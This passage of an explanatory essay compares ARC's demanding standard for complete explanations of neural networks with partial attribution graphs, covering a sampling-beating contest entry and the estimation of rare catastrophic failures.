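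A good estimate doesn't require understanding the network. The contest entry *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reported a score 4.2 times better than the contest's sampling reference. It runs every network on the same carefully spaced set of points, instead of random samples, and averages the results. The contest allows this, but the method would explain a particular network no better than measuring that network's accuracy would.

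### How complete an explanation has to be

ARC's standard is useful because it is hard to satisfy with a plausible story. The account of running maxima in the ten-number network is correct but can't predict the network's accuracy, so it must be missing something important. An attribution graph has no comparable test. Its error terms show how much input it leaves unexplained, but not whether the missing part would change the answer on other prompts.

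The standard also has drawbacks. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says that a full explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, and that an algorithm would read it instead. ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability. Someone who wants to know how a model got from Dallas to Austin would learn more from a partial graph.

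A requirement to estimate only one number would also be too easy to meet, since the explanation could just include that number. ARC therefore wants the same explanation to support good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

Some questions need a more complete explanation than others. A partial explanation and one well-chosen patch are enough to find out whether a network compares two numbers or only checks the sign of the first. But neither sampling nor a partial explanation can rule out a rare failure. In an example from ARC, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Estimating its probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each one separately, with about 3 million runs in total. This second method fails if the explanation has missed a connection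 between the conditions.
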